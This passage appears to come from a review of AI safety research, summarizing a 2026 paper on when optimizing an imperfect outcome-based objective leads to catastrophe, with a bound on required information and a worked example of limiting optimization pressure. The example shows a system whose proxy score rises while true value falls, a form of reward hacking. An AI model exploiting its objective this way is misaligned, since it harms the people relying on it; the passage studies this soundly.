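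The proofs assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible, and the agent is safe only if its mentors are. The ideal version of the agent also cannot be computed. Mentors would need to take control often for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule used in the capability proof, random handovers alone would give mentors control of about 70 per cent of steps around the millionth step and 26 per cent around the billionth.

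### Limiting how hard a system optimizes

If developers can't make the objective or the uncertainty estimates reliable enough, they can limit how hard the system optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which developers would have to do so. It considers a system that knows exactly how its actions affect the world and maximizes an objective that depends only on outcomes and imperfectly represents what its designer wants.

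One definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. A policy chosen without any knowledge of the world is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A highly capable system pursuing an arbitrary objective could do far more damage, because it can rearrange the world to suit that objective. An expected result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold chosen between these two outcomes.

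Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that an objective must contain to keep the result above the threshold:

information ≥ D / attainability.

Attainability is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a fully informed system could bring about any one outcome. D measures how far the threshold is above the result of maximizing an arbitrary objective. The designer doesn't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to rank many alternatives correctly. If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves 0.01 (including an allowance for variation), and attainability is one in a billion, then D is about 2.3 bits and the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion such choices.

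The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The values of different outcomes are independent and follow the same probability distribution, so learning that one power cut is bad reveals nothing about another.
- The value of an outcome is unrelated to whether the system can achieve it.
- The designer fixes the objective before the system learns about its environment.

Independence is the least realistic of these, since people's preferences follow general patterns that a model can learn. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes in known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and values are independent between groups. They argue that the information required could remain enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same environments, so a whole group may be hardly more attainable than a single outcome. The extension still leaves out patterns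 that connect the groups. The theorem therefore identifies one set of conditions that leads to catastrophe but doesn't show that real AI systems meet them.

A second theorem shows that limited optimization can help even when the objective contains very little information. It assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes. The system starts from an even mix of the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment, and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from that mix. A parameter λ sets the optimization pressure and corresponds to 1/β in preference training. If some of the starting policies can turn out better than others, there is an objective and a positive λ that together do better than the starting mix.

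A small example shows why moderate pressure can work best. Suppose 1,000 policies looked equally good in advance. In the actual environment, 500 are worth 0.6 and score 1 on the objective, 499 are worth 0.4 and score 0, and one is worth −1 but scores 2. The system gives each policy a weight proportional to e^(λ × score).

| Optimization pressure λ | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
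| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.98 | −0.96 |

The score rises throughout, so a developer who saw only the score would not know when to stop. The theorem doesn't identify the best λ either, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues mention keeping a trained model close to its starting point and stopping training early as practical ways to limit optimization. Both also limit how useful the system can become.

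Marklund and colleagues consider it more promising to keep updating the objective while the system acts. People could correct the objective after seeing the results, and the system could ask about outcomes whose value is unclear. The theorem on catastrophe assumes a fixed objective, so it doesn't apply to such a system. The researchers leave open when continual updating would be enough to prevent catastrophe.
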